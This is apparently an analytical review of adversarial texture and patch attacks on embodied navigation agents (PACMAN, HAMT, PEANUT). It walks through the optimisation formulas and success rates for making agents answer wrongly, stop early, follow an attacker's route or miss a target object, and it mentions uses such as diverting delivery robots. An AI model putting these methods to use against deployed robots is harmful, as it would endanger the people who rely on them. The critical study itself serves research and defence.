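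A weight of −0.04 has little effect, but the formula can produce larger negative weights when one view dominates. With raw weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10, the third and fifth views would each get about −1.28, and the fourth 6.03. A negative weight reverses the direction of the attack, so an object that appears only in the third view would change in a way that helps the agent. This may not happen in practice. Liu and colleagues use a different symbol for the weights in their update formula without explaining why, so their program may rescale them first.

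Dividing by the variance instead of the usual standard deviation also affects the size of the steps. If all the raw weights were ten times smaller, the normalised weights would be about ten times larger, but the ranking of the views would stay the same.

### Repainting the objects in those views

The attacker then lists the objects that appear in the selected views. Liu and colleagues call these contextual objects and alter all of them in their main experiments. The list can include the object in the question. For a question about where a cup was, for example, they altered the cup, a chessboard and a sofa.

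For object $m$ with texture $T_m$, one update is

$$T_m\leftarrow T_m+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big(\mathbf{x}_m\in\Phi(\mathbf{S}_k)\big)\cdot\tilde{w}_k\cdot\nabla_{T_m}J.$$

Here $\mathbf{S}_k$ is one of the selected views, $\Phi(\mathbf{S}_k)$ is the set of objects in it, and $\tilde{w}_k$ is its weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the view contains the object and 0 otherwise. As before, $J$ is the negative of the correct answer's probability, and its gradient is backpropagated through the differentiable renderer. Liu and colleagues print the gradient of the probability itself after the plus sign, which would make the agent more accurate. Their stated aim is the opposite, so this is presumably a sign error.

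In the first example above, a sofa that appears in views 3 and 4 would get a total weight of 1.87 + 4.73 = 6.60. A laptop that appears only in view 4 would get 4.73, and a lamp that appears only in view 5 would get −0.04. The attack would therefore repaint the sofa and the laptop and leave the lamp almost unchanged.

To run this procedure, an attacker needs the agent's weights, the question, the correct answer and a route to compute the views from. The attacker also computes a new set of textures for each question, although Liu and colleagues found that the textures keep much of their effect when the question or the starting point changes.

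### How often the agent answers wrongly

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on the EQA-v1 test set, which in their version has 933 questions in 58 houses. The agent started 10, 30 or 50 actions from the target object and navigated on its own. The attack could change colours in the rendered frame by at most 32 of 255 levels.

For comparison, they ran two earlier attacks designed for static 3D scenes, MeshAdv by Xiao and colleagues and another by Zeng and colleagues, both published in 2019. PACMAN's answer accuracy was as follows.

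| Objects in the house | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| Altered with MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Altered with Zeng and colleagues' attack | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| Altered with Liu and colleagues' attack | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

The accuracy on unaltered houses is normal for PACMAN, so the attack did not start from an unusually weak copy of the agent. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), which compares several agents on the same task, lists accuracies of 50.21%, 42.26% and 40.76% for PACMAN after reinforcement learning.

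An accuracy of 3 to 6% is well below what an agent could get without looking at anything. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), which tests programs that read only the question, reports that "brown" is the most common answer in EQA-v1, with 1,984 occurrences. Liu and colleagues' version has 8,985 questions, so if the counts carry over, an agent that always replied "brown" would be right about 22% of the time. If the textures had only made the objects unrecognisable, the agent could still have fallen back on common answers. The much lower accuracy suggests that the textures steer the agent towards wrong answers, as one would expect of an attack that directly minimises the probability of the right answer.

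Many of the published wrong answers would be plausible in another house. After Liu and colleagues altered the sink and its tap, the agent answered that the sink was in the kitchen instead of the bathroom. When they altered the cup, the chessboard and the sofa, it answered that the cup was in a bedroom instead of the living room.

Answers to colour questions need more careful interpretation because the attack itself changes colours. In one example, the agent called a white mirror black, which is an error because a change of 32 levels cannot turn white into black. In another, it called a brown cabinet yellow. This case is less clear, since a small shift could make a light brown look yellowish. Liu and colleagues checked whether people could still recognise the altered objects but did not ask them what colour the objects were, so some of the agent's "wrong" colours might be answers that a person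 would also give.

They also attacked a related task, embodied visual recognition, in which the agent starts close to a partly hidden object and has to name it. The agent, Embodied Mask R-CNN, was right 89.91% of the time with unaltered objects and 18.32% of the time under attack. In one example it failed to recognise a bed after they altered a sofa, a cabinet, a stereo set, a heater and a carpet. The bed is not on their list of altered objects, so altering its surroundings seems to have been enough to cause the failure. They give no results for MeshAdv or Zeng and colleagues' attack on this task, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to their method.

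### One object or the whole room

To find out how much the surroundings contribute, Liu and colleagues varied the number of altered objects, $M$, from one to six, with the agent starting 30 actions away. The attack became much stronger as $M$ increased, then levelled off at around five. They say this is because three frames rarely show more than five or six objects.

They then separated the questions by type. For location and composition questions (which room something is in, or what stands on it), they report that the attack on several objects outperforms the attack on one object "with 4.67% and 28.51%, respectively". For colour questions, the corresponding figures are 3.56% and 9.88%. They describe the percentages as attack success rates, but a rate of 4.67% against 28.51% would make the attack on several objects far weaker, which contradicts their claim.

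The figures make sense as the agent's remaining accuracy. Altering several objects would then leave it at 4.67% on location and composition questions and 3.56% on colour questions. The overall accuracy of 4.26% at 30 actions falls between the two, as it should. The first pair of figures could instead give the advantage on location and composition questions separately, but the attack would then succeed on under 10% of colour questions, which is hard to reconcile with such a low overall accuracy.

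If the figures are accuracies, attacking several objects instead of one lowers accuracy by about 24 percentage points on location and composition questions, but only by about six on colour questions. This fits the agent's attention maps, which highlight the surrounding furniture when the question is about a room and mostly the object itself when the question is about its colour. An attacker who wants the agent to get a mirror's colour wrong can achieve most of the effect by attacking one object, probably the mirror, but has to attack several to make the agent name the wrong room for a chessboard.

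The comparison has a weakness, because the limit of 32/255 applies to each pixel. If one sofa fills 6% of the frame and five objects together fill 30%, an attacker who repaints all five can change five times as many pixels under the same limit. Liu and colleagues describe the change as spread over several objects, but do not say that they reduced the change to each one. The larger area may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of context.

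This also affects the comparison with MeshAdv and Zeng and colleagues' attack. The limit of 32/255 appears among the general settings, so it presumably applied to all three attacks, but Liu and colleagues do not say how many objects the two earlier attacks altered. If each altered only one object, it had much less surface to change.

A rough calculation suggests this could explain the whole difference. In the counts from *Blindfold Baselines*, brown, grey and black together make up about 59% of answers, and bedroom, living room and bathroom about 26%. Location and composition questions should therefore make up between 26% and 41% of the total. Weighting the single-object accuracies of 28.51% and 9.88% by those proportions gives an overall accuracy of about 15% to 17%. MeshAdv reduced accuracy to 15.34% at the same distance, and Zeng and colleagues' attack reduced it to 16.38%.

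So when Liu and colleagues' attack is limited to altering one object, it seems to do about as well as the static attacks, even though it still scores and weights the views. The calculation is only suggestive, because it relies on the reading of the percentages above and assumes that the test questions resemble the whole dataset. A direct test would be to let MeshAdv alter every object in the selected views and see whether any difference remained.

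### Making the agent stop early

The navigation results come from a separate attack, in which Liu and colleagues computed textures that make the agent stop while it is still on its way. The answer accuracies and distances below therefore come from different sets of textures, so they cannot show that PACMAN answered wrongly because it had stopped too far from the object.

They also tested the textures on NAV-React, an agent that navigates without a recurrent memory. They computed the textures against PACMAN and then placed NAV-React in the altered houses. The table gives results for agents that start 50 actions from the target, which is 5.68 m on average (the reported progress plus the final distance).

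| Objects in the house | PACMAN, final distance | PACMAN, closest approach | NAV-React, final distance | NAV-React, closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.82 m | 1.99 m | 4.17 m | 2.08 m |
| Altered with MeshAdv | 3.90 m | 2.33 m | 4.25 m | 2.47 m |
| Altered with Zeng and colleagues' attack | 3.88 m | 2.43 m | 4.21 m | 2.32 m |
| Altered with Liu and colleagues' attack | 5.58 m | 5.33 m | 5.70 m | 5.47 m |

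PACMAN normally ends 1.86 m closer to the target than it started, but under Liu and colleagues' attack it ends only 0.10 m closer. Its closest distance to the target during the attack averaged 5.33 m, so it wasn't generally reaching the object and then wandering off.

The other two attacks barely change the final distance. This is weaker evidence for the spatiotemporal method than it looks, because both attacks were designed to disrupt recognition, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether they adapted them to make the agent stop. If the attacks altered only the target object, an agent in another room would not have seen the change.

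At short range, final distance is a poor measure of this kind of attack's effect. When PACMAN starts 10 actions from the target, it is 1.15 m away. It ends 1.05 m away in unaltered houses and 1.06 m away in altered ones, but its closest distance to the target rises from 0.26 m to 0.90 m. So the agent normally walks up to the object and past it, and under attack it hardly gets near. Das and colleagues had already reported that reinforcement learning makes their agent overshoot. NAV-React even ends closer to the target under attack, at 1.22 m rather than 1.37 m, because an agent that overshoots would end closer if it stood still.

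### How much does history matter?

Liu and colleagues varied the number of selected views $K$ from one to five and found that more views only modestly improved the attack on the agent's answers. They attribute this to the additional views containing mostly the same objects, which is expected when five frames span a metre at most. One well-chosen frame may show nearly everything there is to repaint. For question answering, these results give little support to their argument that the attack is strong because it uses the agent's interaction history.

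For navigation, the attack improved more clearly as $K$ increased and was close to its best at $K=3$. History could plausibly matter more here, because a moving agent passes different objects and PACMAN's planner has a memory of earlier views. But more views also add objects to the attack, up to the limit of five that Liu and colleagues set for this experiment, so the improvement could come from the extra objects instead of the agent's memory. They did not compare the highest-scoring views with three random views or the three most recent ones, which would have shown whether the scoring itself helps.

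The NAV-React result suggests that the attack can work on an agent without long-term memory. Without the attack, NAV-React ends 4.17 m from the target. Under attack, it ends 5.70 m away, slightly farther than where it started. It keeps no record of its earlier route, so the textures must affect its decisions through what it sees at the time.

NAV-React does use some history, though. Das and colleagues report that it chooses each action from the last five frames, which worked best of the versions they tried. The experiment therefore shows only that the attack does not need a memory of the whole route, and the attack may still exploit the relation between a few successive frames.

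It is also unclear how the textures defeat this agent. Das and colleagues gave their reactive agent no stop action and let it run for 100 actions. Textures that make PACMAN stop could not stop such an agent, though they might keep it turning or moving back and forth. Liu and colleagues may have added a stop action to their copy, but they do not mention one, and the distances fit either explanation.

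The experiments support using several views to find objects worth altering. They do not establish that the attack exploits how an agent remembers its past, and the number of altered objects is at least as good an explanation for the attack's strength.

### Synthetic houses and their furniture

All of these results come from the synthetic houses of EQA-v1, which may make the attack look stronger than it would be elsewhere. PACMAN processes images with a small network of four convolutional blocks, which Das and colleagues trained on rendered images from the same simulator. The houses reuse a limited stock of furniture models, so the network may have learned that the exact colours of one sofa model indicate a living room. Repainting that sofa would remove a cue that would be less reliable in real homes, where furniture varies more. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent trained on scans of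 real buildings, and they left experiments in physical rooms, with projected or 3D-printed textures, to future work.

Their navigation examples also show how much an intruder would have to change. In one house they repainted two doors and a rug, and the agent stopped at the planner's fifth decision. In another they repainted a plant, a door and a window, and it stopped at the fourth. A visitor could swap a rug or a plant fairly easily, but repainting doors and windows unnoticed would be hard.

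## Textures that stop or redirect agents following instructions

Liu and colleagues made an agent stop early by repainting several objects in synthetic houses. In a 2025 paper at WACV, a computer-vision conference, Yang and colleagues recoloured a single object in a scan of a real building and tried to control the agent more closely. One version of their attack makes the agent stop when it reaches the object. The other sends the agent from the object along a route the attacker has chosen. They suggest that an attacker might end a surveillance drone's rounds early or divert a delivery robot.

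The attacker knows the building and the agent's weights, but not which instruction the agent will receive or how it will approach the object. The same colours must therefore work on an agent looking for the kitchen and on one heading for an upstairs bedroom.

### How HAMT chooses a move

The target is HAMT, which Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2021) introduced in *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*. HAMT moves between fixed viewpoints in the Matterport3D buildings. At each viewpoint it receives a panorama split into 36 images, each facing a different direction. A vision transformer turns each image into a list of numbers, and the agent adds the image's direction and a label for whether a neighbouring viewpoint lies that way. HAMT then gives a probability to each neighbouring viewpoint and to stopping, and takes the most probable option.

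Earlier agents compressed their past observations into a fixed-size memory. HAMT keeps a separate entry for each past panorama and relates them all at every step to the instruction and the current view. Chen, Guhur and colleagues compared this with a recurrent memory, using the same image features. HAMT's memory raised the success rate from 60.9% to 65.5% in buildings seen in training and from 52.2% to 54.4% in new ones. With better image features and more training, the final agent reached 76% in the familiar buildings and 66% in the new ones.

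This memory helps an attacker because it retains images of the altered sofa after the agent can no longer see it, but it also retains the panoramas from before the sofa came into view.

### A loss for a whole route

Yang and colleagues write the attacker's route as a series of viewpoints $\hat v_0, \hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_L$ followed by a stop, which can be called $\hat v_{L+1}$. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for one episode is

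$$\ell(T)=-\sum_{t=0}^{L+1}\ln \pi\big(\hat v_t \mid I,\ \tau,\ \hat v_{<t},\ o(T)\big).$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $\tau$ is the path the agent took to the object, $\hat v_{<t}$ is the part of the attacker's route the agent has already covered, and $o(T)$ is the sequence of panoramas so far, which depend on the texture $T$. Each term is small when the agent assigns a high probability to the next move on the attacker's route. For the stop attack, the route is empty, so the only term is the negative log-probability of stopping at the object.

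The loss does not reliably predict what the agent will do, because the agent always takes its most probable option. Suppose the route consists of two moves and a stop. If one texture gives these decisions probabilities of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.7, the loss is about 1.47, and the agent follows the whole route because each probability is above one half. Another texture might give 0.95, 0.95 and 0.4, for a lower loss of about 1.02. But if the remaining 0.6 at the last step is the probability of walking on, the agent keeps walking and misses the attacker's destination.

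They avoid part of this problem in how they choose the final texture. They save the texture every 30 rounds, run the agent on a few held-out episodes, and keep the version that makes the agent's path most similar to the attacker's route, as measured by nDTW.

To save memory, the optimisation renders the altered object only at the viewpoint beside it and the next two along the attacker's route. The loss still counts any later decisions, which the texture can affect through HAMT's memory, but the optimisation doesn't include how the object looks from farther along the route.

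### Six episodes per texture

The experiments use Room-to-Room (R2R) and the larger dataset RxR, which Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Room-Across-Room*. The RxR instructions are in English, Hindi and Telugu and average 78 words, more than twice as many as in R2R. The paths average eight hops, compared with five in R2R. The researchers varied the path lengths so that agents could not do well just by guessing the usual length.

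To build a test case, Yang and colleagues take an episode that the agent has not seen in training and look for a chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or television along its path. The object must fill at least 40% of one of the 36 images at some viewpoint, and at least five training episodes must also pass through that viewpoint. They drop any training episode that reaches the object by the same path as the test episode, so the texture is always tested on a new approach. The attacker's destination is a viewpoint at least three metres from the user's destination, and the attacker's route is the shortest path to it from the object.

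This gives 273 test cases for R2R, with 68 objects in 39 buildings. For RxR, where each attack takes longer to compute, the sample is 254 cases with 20 objects in nine buildings. Test cases often share an object, so there are fewer independent trials than test cases, especially for RxR.

Each texture comes from very little data. The appendix by Yang and colleagues lists 1,735 episodes for computing the R2R textures, about six per attack, and 577 for choosing among saved versions, about two per attack. Since R2R has three instructions per path, six episodes may cover only two or three different approaches to the object.

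In the test, the researchers move the agent along the correct path until it reaches the object. The agent then chooses its own moves until it stops.

### Making the agent stop

The table gives the share of episodes in which HAMT stops at the object.

| Episodes | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| R2R, used to compute the texture | 1.80% | 98.28% |
| R2R, used to choose the final version | 1.97% | 80.70% |
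| R2R, new | 0.98% | 75.98% |
| RxR, used to compute the texture | 13.68% | 46.05% |
| RxR, used to choose the final version | 13.91% | 33.04% |
| RxR, new | 14.17% | 25.20% |

The attack works very well on R2R. Yang and colleagues left out episodes whose path already ends at the object, since stopping there would be correct. The percentages for new episodes are consistent with 2 and 155 stops out of 204. Yang and colleagues suggest that such objects could create no-go zones, where any agent of this kind stops regardless of what its user wants.

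The effect on RxR is much weaker, with 64 stops instead of 36 in 254 new episodes. Even on the episodes used to compute it, the texture stops the agent less than half the time. So the main difficulty on RxR is finding a texture that works at all, even though the optimisation ran for 600 rounds instead of the 300 used for R2R.

They attribute the difference between RxR and R2R to path length. Episodes last about 10.5 steps on RxR and 6.1 on R2R, and the attack needs the agent to stop at around step four to six. An agent trained on RxR has learned that episodes rarely end that early, so the texture has to overcome its tendency to keep moving. R2R episodes normally end close to step four to six, so the agent's learned tendency to stop around then may even help the attacker.

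An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers makes this explanation less certain. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) cut RxR paths and their instructions short at various points and measured how likely HAMT was to stop. The probability averaged 0.65, or 0.72 with an added sentence such as "This is your destination", and stayed roughly constant across path lengths. It was about 0.36 lower if the instruction contained one more step. So HAMT often stops early on RxR when it has reached the end of its instruction.

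In the stop attack, the agent still has instructions to follow when it reaches the object. On RxR, probably around half of a long text remains. This remaining text may be the larger obstacle to the attack, which would fit the dataset's purpose of making agents depend more on language. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the agent being early in its path, when much of the instruction is usually left. Running the attack with short and long instructions for the same path would help separate the two.

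The RxR percentages are consistent with counting all 254 test cases, so the filter meant to remove paths that end at the object seems to have removed none. If Yang and colleagues didn't apply it to RxR, some of the 36 stops without an attack were correct, which may also help explain the high rate of stopping at unaltered objects.

### Sending the agent somewhere else

Tests of the route attack on new episodes measure how often the agent ends within three metres of the attacker's destination and how often it ends within three metres of the user's. The first rate shows how well the attack controls the agent, and a drop in the second shows disruption.

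| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, altered | RxR, unaltered | RxR, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Passes or stops at the attacker's destination | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |
| Stops at the user's destination | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |

On R2R, the attack raises arrivals at the attacker's destination from 10 to 59 of 273 episodes and reduces arrivals at the user's from 225 to 147. On RxR, it raises arrivals at the attacker's destination from 14 to 52 of 254 episodes and reduces arrivals at the user's from 150 to 65. On both datasets, the attack prevents more arrivals at the user's destination than it adds at the attacker's. An attacker therefore has a good chance of making a delivery fail, but usually can't get the parcel brought to a particular room.

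Some arrivals at the attacker's destination could be accidents, because a lost agent will sometimes stop near the place the attacker chose. The unaltered episodes give a rough idea of how often this happens. On R2R, 48 of them miss the user's destination, and 10 of those (about 21%) end at the attacker's. With altered objects, 126 episodes miss the user's destination. If the texture merely confused the agent, about 26 of them should end at the attacker's destination by the same proportion, but 59 do. On RxR, by the same calculation, about 25 arrivals would be expected, and the actual number is 52.

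So roughly half the arrivals seem to result from real control over the agent. This estimate is crude, because an agent that fails without an attack may go wrong in different ways from one confused by an altered sofa. The two destinations can also be as little as three metres apart, in which case an agent that stops between them counts as reaching both.

Yang and colleagues don't report a test with random colours of the same strength. Such a test would show how much of the disruption comes from the optimised pattern and how much from any strangely coloured furniture. The evidence that the textures can steer agents to a chosen place depends less on this test, because random colours should be much less able to make agents reach that place more often.

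On RxR, the agent passes within three metres of the attacker's destination in nearly four-fifths of episodes but stops there in only a fifth. It seems to turn the way the attacker wants and then keep walking. The paper again suggests path length as the reason, since the path to the object plus the attacker's route is two to three steps shorter than a normal RxR path.

The low nDTW on RxR fits this. Similarity to the attacker's route rises only from 14.44 to 21.25 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 30.60 to 46.65 on R2R. A path can follow the attacker's route exactly and still score poorly if it continues past the end. For example, if an agent follows a four-point route and then continues in a straight line for four hops of two metres, the extra points are 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres from the end of the route, so the score is $\exp(-20/12)$, or about 19. However, an agent that wanders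 for longer also passes more places by chance, and the paper doesn't give the lengths of the attacked paths, so the 78.74% may overstate how well the texture steers the agent.

The route attack is also only moderately successful on the R2R episodes used to compute the textures. The agent ends at the attacker's destination in 30.26% of them, not far above the 21.61% on new episodes. The stop attack succeeds in 98.28% and 75.98%, respectively. Making an agent take several unusual decisions in a row is evidently much harder than making it take one, even when the attacker knows the instruction and the approach.

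### Viewpoints, colours and computing time

The effects of rendered viewpoints, colour limits, instructions and optimisation rounds described earlier come from a smaller R2R test than the main result, so the normal settings give 19.05% there instead of 21.61%. Yang and colleagues say in their appendix that they ran these comparisons on a random sample of 34 of the 68 objects and 147 of the 273 test cases to save computing time. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

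| Change from the normal settings | Arrivals in 147 new episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (3 viewpoints, colour limit 0.3, 3 instructions, 300 rounds) | 28 | 19.05% |
| 1 rendered viewpoint | 6 | 4.08% |
| 2 rendered viewpoints | 18 | 12.25% |
| Colour limit 0.1 | 24 | 16.33% |
| Colour limit 0.5 | 33 | 22.45% |
| 1 instruction per path | 19 | 12.93% |
| 2 instructions per path | 26 | 17.69% |
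| 600 rounds | 39 | 26.53% |
| 900 rounds | 39 | 26.53% |

The number of rendered viewpoints has the clearest effect. When the texture is optimised for only one, the agent reaches the attacker's destination about as often as it did with unaltered objects in the full test (3.66%), so the attacker has almost no control over where it ends up. The experiments used at most three viewpoints, so the attack might improve further with four or five.

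The effect of the colour limit is much less certain, because the results at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are only four and five episodes apart. In the 306 episodes used for choosing textures, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 increased arrivals only from 66 to 67. A second instruction helps in both sets of episodes, but the benefit of a third is similarly doubtful, because it adds two arrivals in new episodes and loses one in the set used for choosing textures.

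Doubling the number of rounds from 300 to 600 also helps in both sets, but a further 300 add nothing in new episodes. The main R2R experiment used only 300 rounds, so more training would have improved its textures. If the same improvement held for all 273 cases, the agent would end at the attacker's destination about 30% of the time.

### Which objects work best

Yang and colleagues also looked for object features that predict a stronger route attack. For each R2R case, they compared how closely the agent's route matched the attacker's before and after the attack, using a statistical model that accounts for several cases sharing an object.

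Size has the clearest effect. For every extra percentage point of the agent's selected view that the object fills beside the altered furniture, nDTW under attack rises by 0.59 points. The selected view is presumably the one facing the agent's next move. nDTW rises by 1.50 points for every extra percentage point that the object fills on average across all the views along the route. Increasing that average from 20% to 30% would therefore add about 15 points, roughly as much as the attack's average effect. No object filled more than 47% of a selected view, so the trend may not continue beyond that.

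Sofas and tables were the easiest categories to exploit, with gains of 15.15 and 8.65 points. Their large size is suspected to be at least part of the reason. The evidence for each category on its own is fairly weak, since the p-values were 0.028 and 0.042 and six categories were tested. There is weaker evidence that textures work better when the episodes used to compute them approach the object from more varied directions.

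Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in how well an attack worked on objects that the instruction mentions and objects that it doesn't (p = 0.467), even though the agent should be looking for the mentioned ones. This is probably because HAMT is little influenced by the names of objects. When Yang, Majumdar and Lee added "Walk towards the" and the name of a nearby object to an instruction, the probability of moving roughly in the object's direction rose by only 0.069. Adding "turn left" or "turn right" had about six times that effect.

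A modest difference could still exist even though the paper found no significant one, since it gives no range for the difference's possible size. But the result helps an attacker, who can choose the largest object on a busy route without knowing which objects users will mention. An agent that matched words to objects more carefully might be easier to attack through the objects named in its instruction, or it might be harder to distract with other objects.

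### What the attacker has to know

All these figures come from tests that start with the agent already at the object. In normal use, some agents would get lost earlier and never see it. With unaltered objects, HAMT succeeded in 82.42% of the R2R test cases but only 69.64% of the full set of episodes from which those cases were drawn. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the selection of cases. Moving the agent along the correct path for the first few steps should also raise the success rate. The 75.98% stop rate therefore applies to agents that reach the object by the right path. The rate among all agents sent past it would probably be lower.

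The attacker also knows every position from which the agent can look, because the test uses the same fixed viewpoints as the optimisation. A real robot would stop half a metre to one side or see the sofa from a lower camera. Anderson, Wu and colleagues point out that the panoramas were taken from about the height of a standing person, often at spots with a commanding view that a robot might not occupy. Textures optimised for a single viewpoint did badly at the next two, so a shift in position could weaken the attack considerably, but these experiments don't measure how much.

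HAMT was trained in these buildings, and the attacker has a textured 3D scan of each, along with example paths and instructions. A burglar could hardly get such a scan of a stranger's house, but a former employee might have one of their old office and could write the instructions themselves. The attacker also needs HAMT's weights, although Li and Jiang later disrupted the same agent without the weights by adding noise to its whole camera image.

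Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Each attack takes 40 to 90 minutes, which Yang and colleagues call substantial. That time adds up for researchers who need hundreds of textures, but it would hardly hinder someone who wants to alter one sofa, even with twice as many rounds.

The use of rendered images is another reason for caution about these results. Anderson, Wu and colleagues built their simulator from photographs because the 3D scans have missing geometry, particularly at windows and mirrors. The attack needs the scans, and rendering views from them lowers success by about six percentage points on R2R. The loss is similar on RxR, where HAMT's success falls from 59.37% with photographs to 53.00% with rendered views. HAMT was trained on photographs, so it may also be easier to mislead in rendered views, which look slightly wrong. Inserting the recoloured objects into the original photographs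 would test this without a robot, and the next step would be to cover a real sofa with the pattern. Yang and colleagues did neither, and they leave open whether the attack would work in a physical building.

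## Patches that hide the object an agent is looking for

Chen and colleagues designed patches that make an agent walk past the object it is searching for, such as a television, without recognising it. This failure is simpler than the one Yang and colleagues had to cause, in which HAMT made a particular decision at the altered object. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, posted in 2024, reported that the patches reduce success by about 40%, but that figure came from searches for a television in one scene. The current version, revised in 2025, covers more kinds of object and reports a smaller average drop in success, from 94.85% to 72.46%.

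### How the agent searches

The attack targets the agent from *PEANUT* by Zhai and Wang (2023). This agent has separate modules for recognising objects, mapping the building, choosing where to look and planning a path, whereas HAMT uses a single network to turn images and text into a move.

Chen and colleagues use Mask R-CNN as the recognition module. This network finds and names the objects in an image and marks which pixels belong to each. The agent uses the depth image to give each labelled pixel a 3D position, then adds the result to a semantic map, a floor plan that stores the predicted contents of each cell. The map has one layer for each object category, plus one each for obstacles, explored areas, the agent's current position and its past positions.

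A second network uses this map to guess where the goal might be. For every unexplored cell, it estimates the probability that the cell contains the goal. In one of Zhai and Wang's examples, it predicts a sofa opposite a television that the agent has already mapped. The agent heads for the cell with the highest value of

$$e^{-d/\lambda}\,z,$$

where $z$ is the estimated probability, $d$ is the walking distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent prefers nearby places. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 m. A cell 10 m away with a probability of 0.6 scores about 0.08, and a cell 2 m away with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.20, so the agent looks in the nearer place first. It repeats the prediction every ten steps, or sooner if it reaches the chosen cell.

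The predicting network takes only the map as input, so a patch can influence it only through the detector's labels. If the detector misses the television, the agent still uses the depth image to map an obstacle there and steer around it, but the map doesn't label the obstacle as a television. Zhai and Wang also trained the network to output zero for places the agent has already explored, so once the agent has looked at the right corner and missed the television, the network sends it to search elsewhere.

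The agent can still recover, because it labels every new frame and may recognise the television on a later visit. It succeeds if it stops within 1 m of an object of the right category, at a place from which the object is visible, in 500 steps or fewer. In one example from Chen and colleagues, it still hadn't detected the patched television after 499 steps.

The attacker needs the detector's weights but nothing from the other modules, so Wang and colleagues list the attack as white-box in their survey. The attack is harder in some buildings because the agent can stop at any object in the target category. If a house has six chairs, hiding one leaves five that the agent can stop beside.

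### Where the cameras go

Chen and colleagues compute the patch from views that surround the object. They place $N$ cameras at equal intervals around a circle of radius $r$, and repeat this for several radii. If the object's centre is at $(c_x, c_y, c_z)$, with $c_y$ as the height, camera $i$ is at

$$\mathbf{p}_i(r)=\left(c_x+r\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{N},\;\; c_y,\;\; c_z+r\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{N}\right)$$

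and faces the object. With 12 cameras on a circle of 2 m, neighbouring cameras are 30 degrees apart and about a metre from each other.

Many of these positions are useless. If the television stands against a wall, cameras behind it capture the wall or the back of the set. The attack therefore renders the unaltered object from each position and keeps only the views in which the detector detects the object with high confidence. Chen and colleagues call this object-aware sampling. It focuses the computation on views in which the detector would otherwise find the television, without manual selection.

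The published formula places every camera level with the centre of the object, so the method samples no views from above or below. But a robot's camera stays at one height and looks down on a low table and up at a television high on the wall. The patch could be weaker from those angles than from level with the object. The sampling also ignores how agents move through the building. It gives a position in the doorway, which nearly every agent will pass through, no more weight than one in a far corner.

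### Raising the detector's error

For each selected view, the attack adds up four error terms from the detector and changes the patch to increase the total. In a detector like Mask R-CNN, these terms measure errors in finding the region that contains an object, naming the object, drawing a box around it, and tracing its outline.

Some of these errors help the attacker more than others. If the detector misses the television or misclassifies it, the map will not show a television. If the detector only traces the outline badly, the map will show a television with a ragged edge, and the agent will drive to it anyway. Maximising the sum may therefore partly favour errors that do little harm. A loss based only on the detector's confidence in the right category would be closer to the attacker's goal, though it might be harder to optimise once that confidence is near zero.

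### Texture first, opacity second

The patch has three colour values at each point and a fourth value for opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid). The idea is to print it on transparent film so that the object shows through. In a simple model of such a film, one colour value of the result is

$$C=\alpha P+(1-\alpha)B,$$

where $P$ is the patch's colour, $B$ is the colour of the object behind it, and $\alpha$ is the opacity on a scale from 0 to 1. If a dark screen has a red value of 0.1, the patch has 0.9 and the opacity is 0.6, the result is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

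Chen and colleagues first optimise the colours with the same opacity everywhere, then fix the colours and optimise the opacity point by point. In the simple model, the derivative of $C$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $P-B$, which is 0.8 here, so increasing the opacity makes the red brighter. The second stage therefore makes the patch more opaque at this point if a brighter red would increase the detector's error, and lets more of the screen show through if a darker red would.

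They also tested how opaque a patch of uniform opacity has to be to hide the television. The table gives the share of views in which the detector misses the television, which is 19.01% with no patch.

| Opacity | Random texture | Optimised texture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.79% | 22.31% |
| 0.4 | 21.49% | 71.90% |
| 0.6 | 15.70% | 90.91% |
| 0.8 | 29.75% | 87.60% |

At an opacity of 0.2, the optimised texture does no better than random colours. This makes sense, because at that opacity, changing the patch from black to full brightness changes the result by only 0.2. At 0.4 and above, the optimised texture is far more effective, so the effect comes from the computed pattern and not just from having something odd on the screen. The random textures vary by 14 points with no clear trend, so the small difference between 0.6 and 0.8 in the last column is probably noise. Chen and colleagues chose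 0.6 to start the second stage.

That stage raised the share of missed views from 89.26% to 98.35%. Part of the gain may come from optimising for longer, since the paper reports no comparison patch whose colours were optimised for the extra steps instead.

It is less clear whether the second stage makes the patch harder to notice, which was its purpose. The optimisation uses the same loss as before, which does not reward a faint patch, so it could even make the patch more solid overall. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that varying the opacity makes the patch less noticeable, and they publish pictures in which it looks more natural. They did not ask people to look for it, and they say that someone should assess how visible it is in real rooms.

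### Success rates

In the navigation tests, they compared the patch with a camouflage that repaints the whole object, which they adapted from Liu and colleagues' attack. The table combines the averages in the paper's current version with the results for the television. The SPL and distance figures are from the first version, which tested only the television.

| Object | Average success, all categories | Television, success | Television, SPL | Television, final distance |
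|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.85% | 100% | 63.03% | 0.04 m |
| Camouflaged | 84.44% | 100% | 56.37% | 0.04 m |
| Patched | 72.46% | 60% | 14.81% | 1.68 m |

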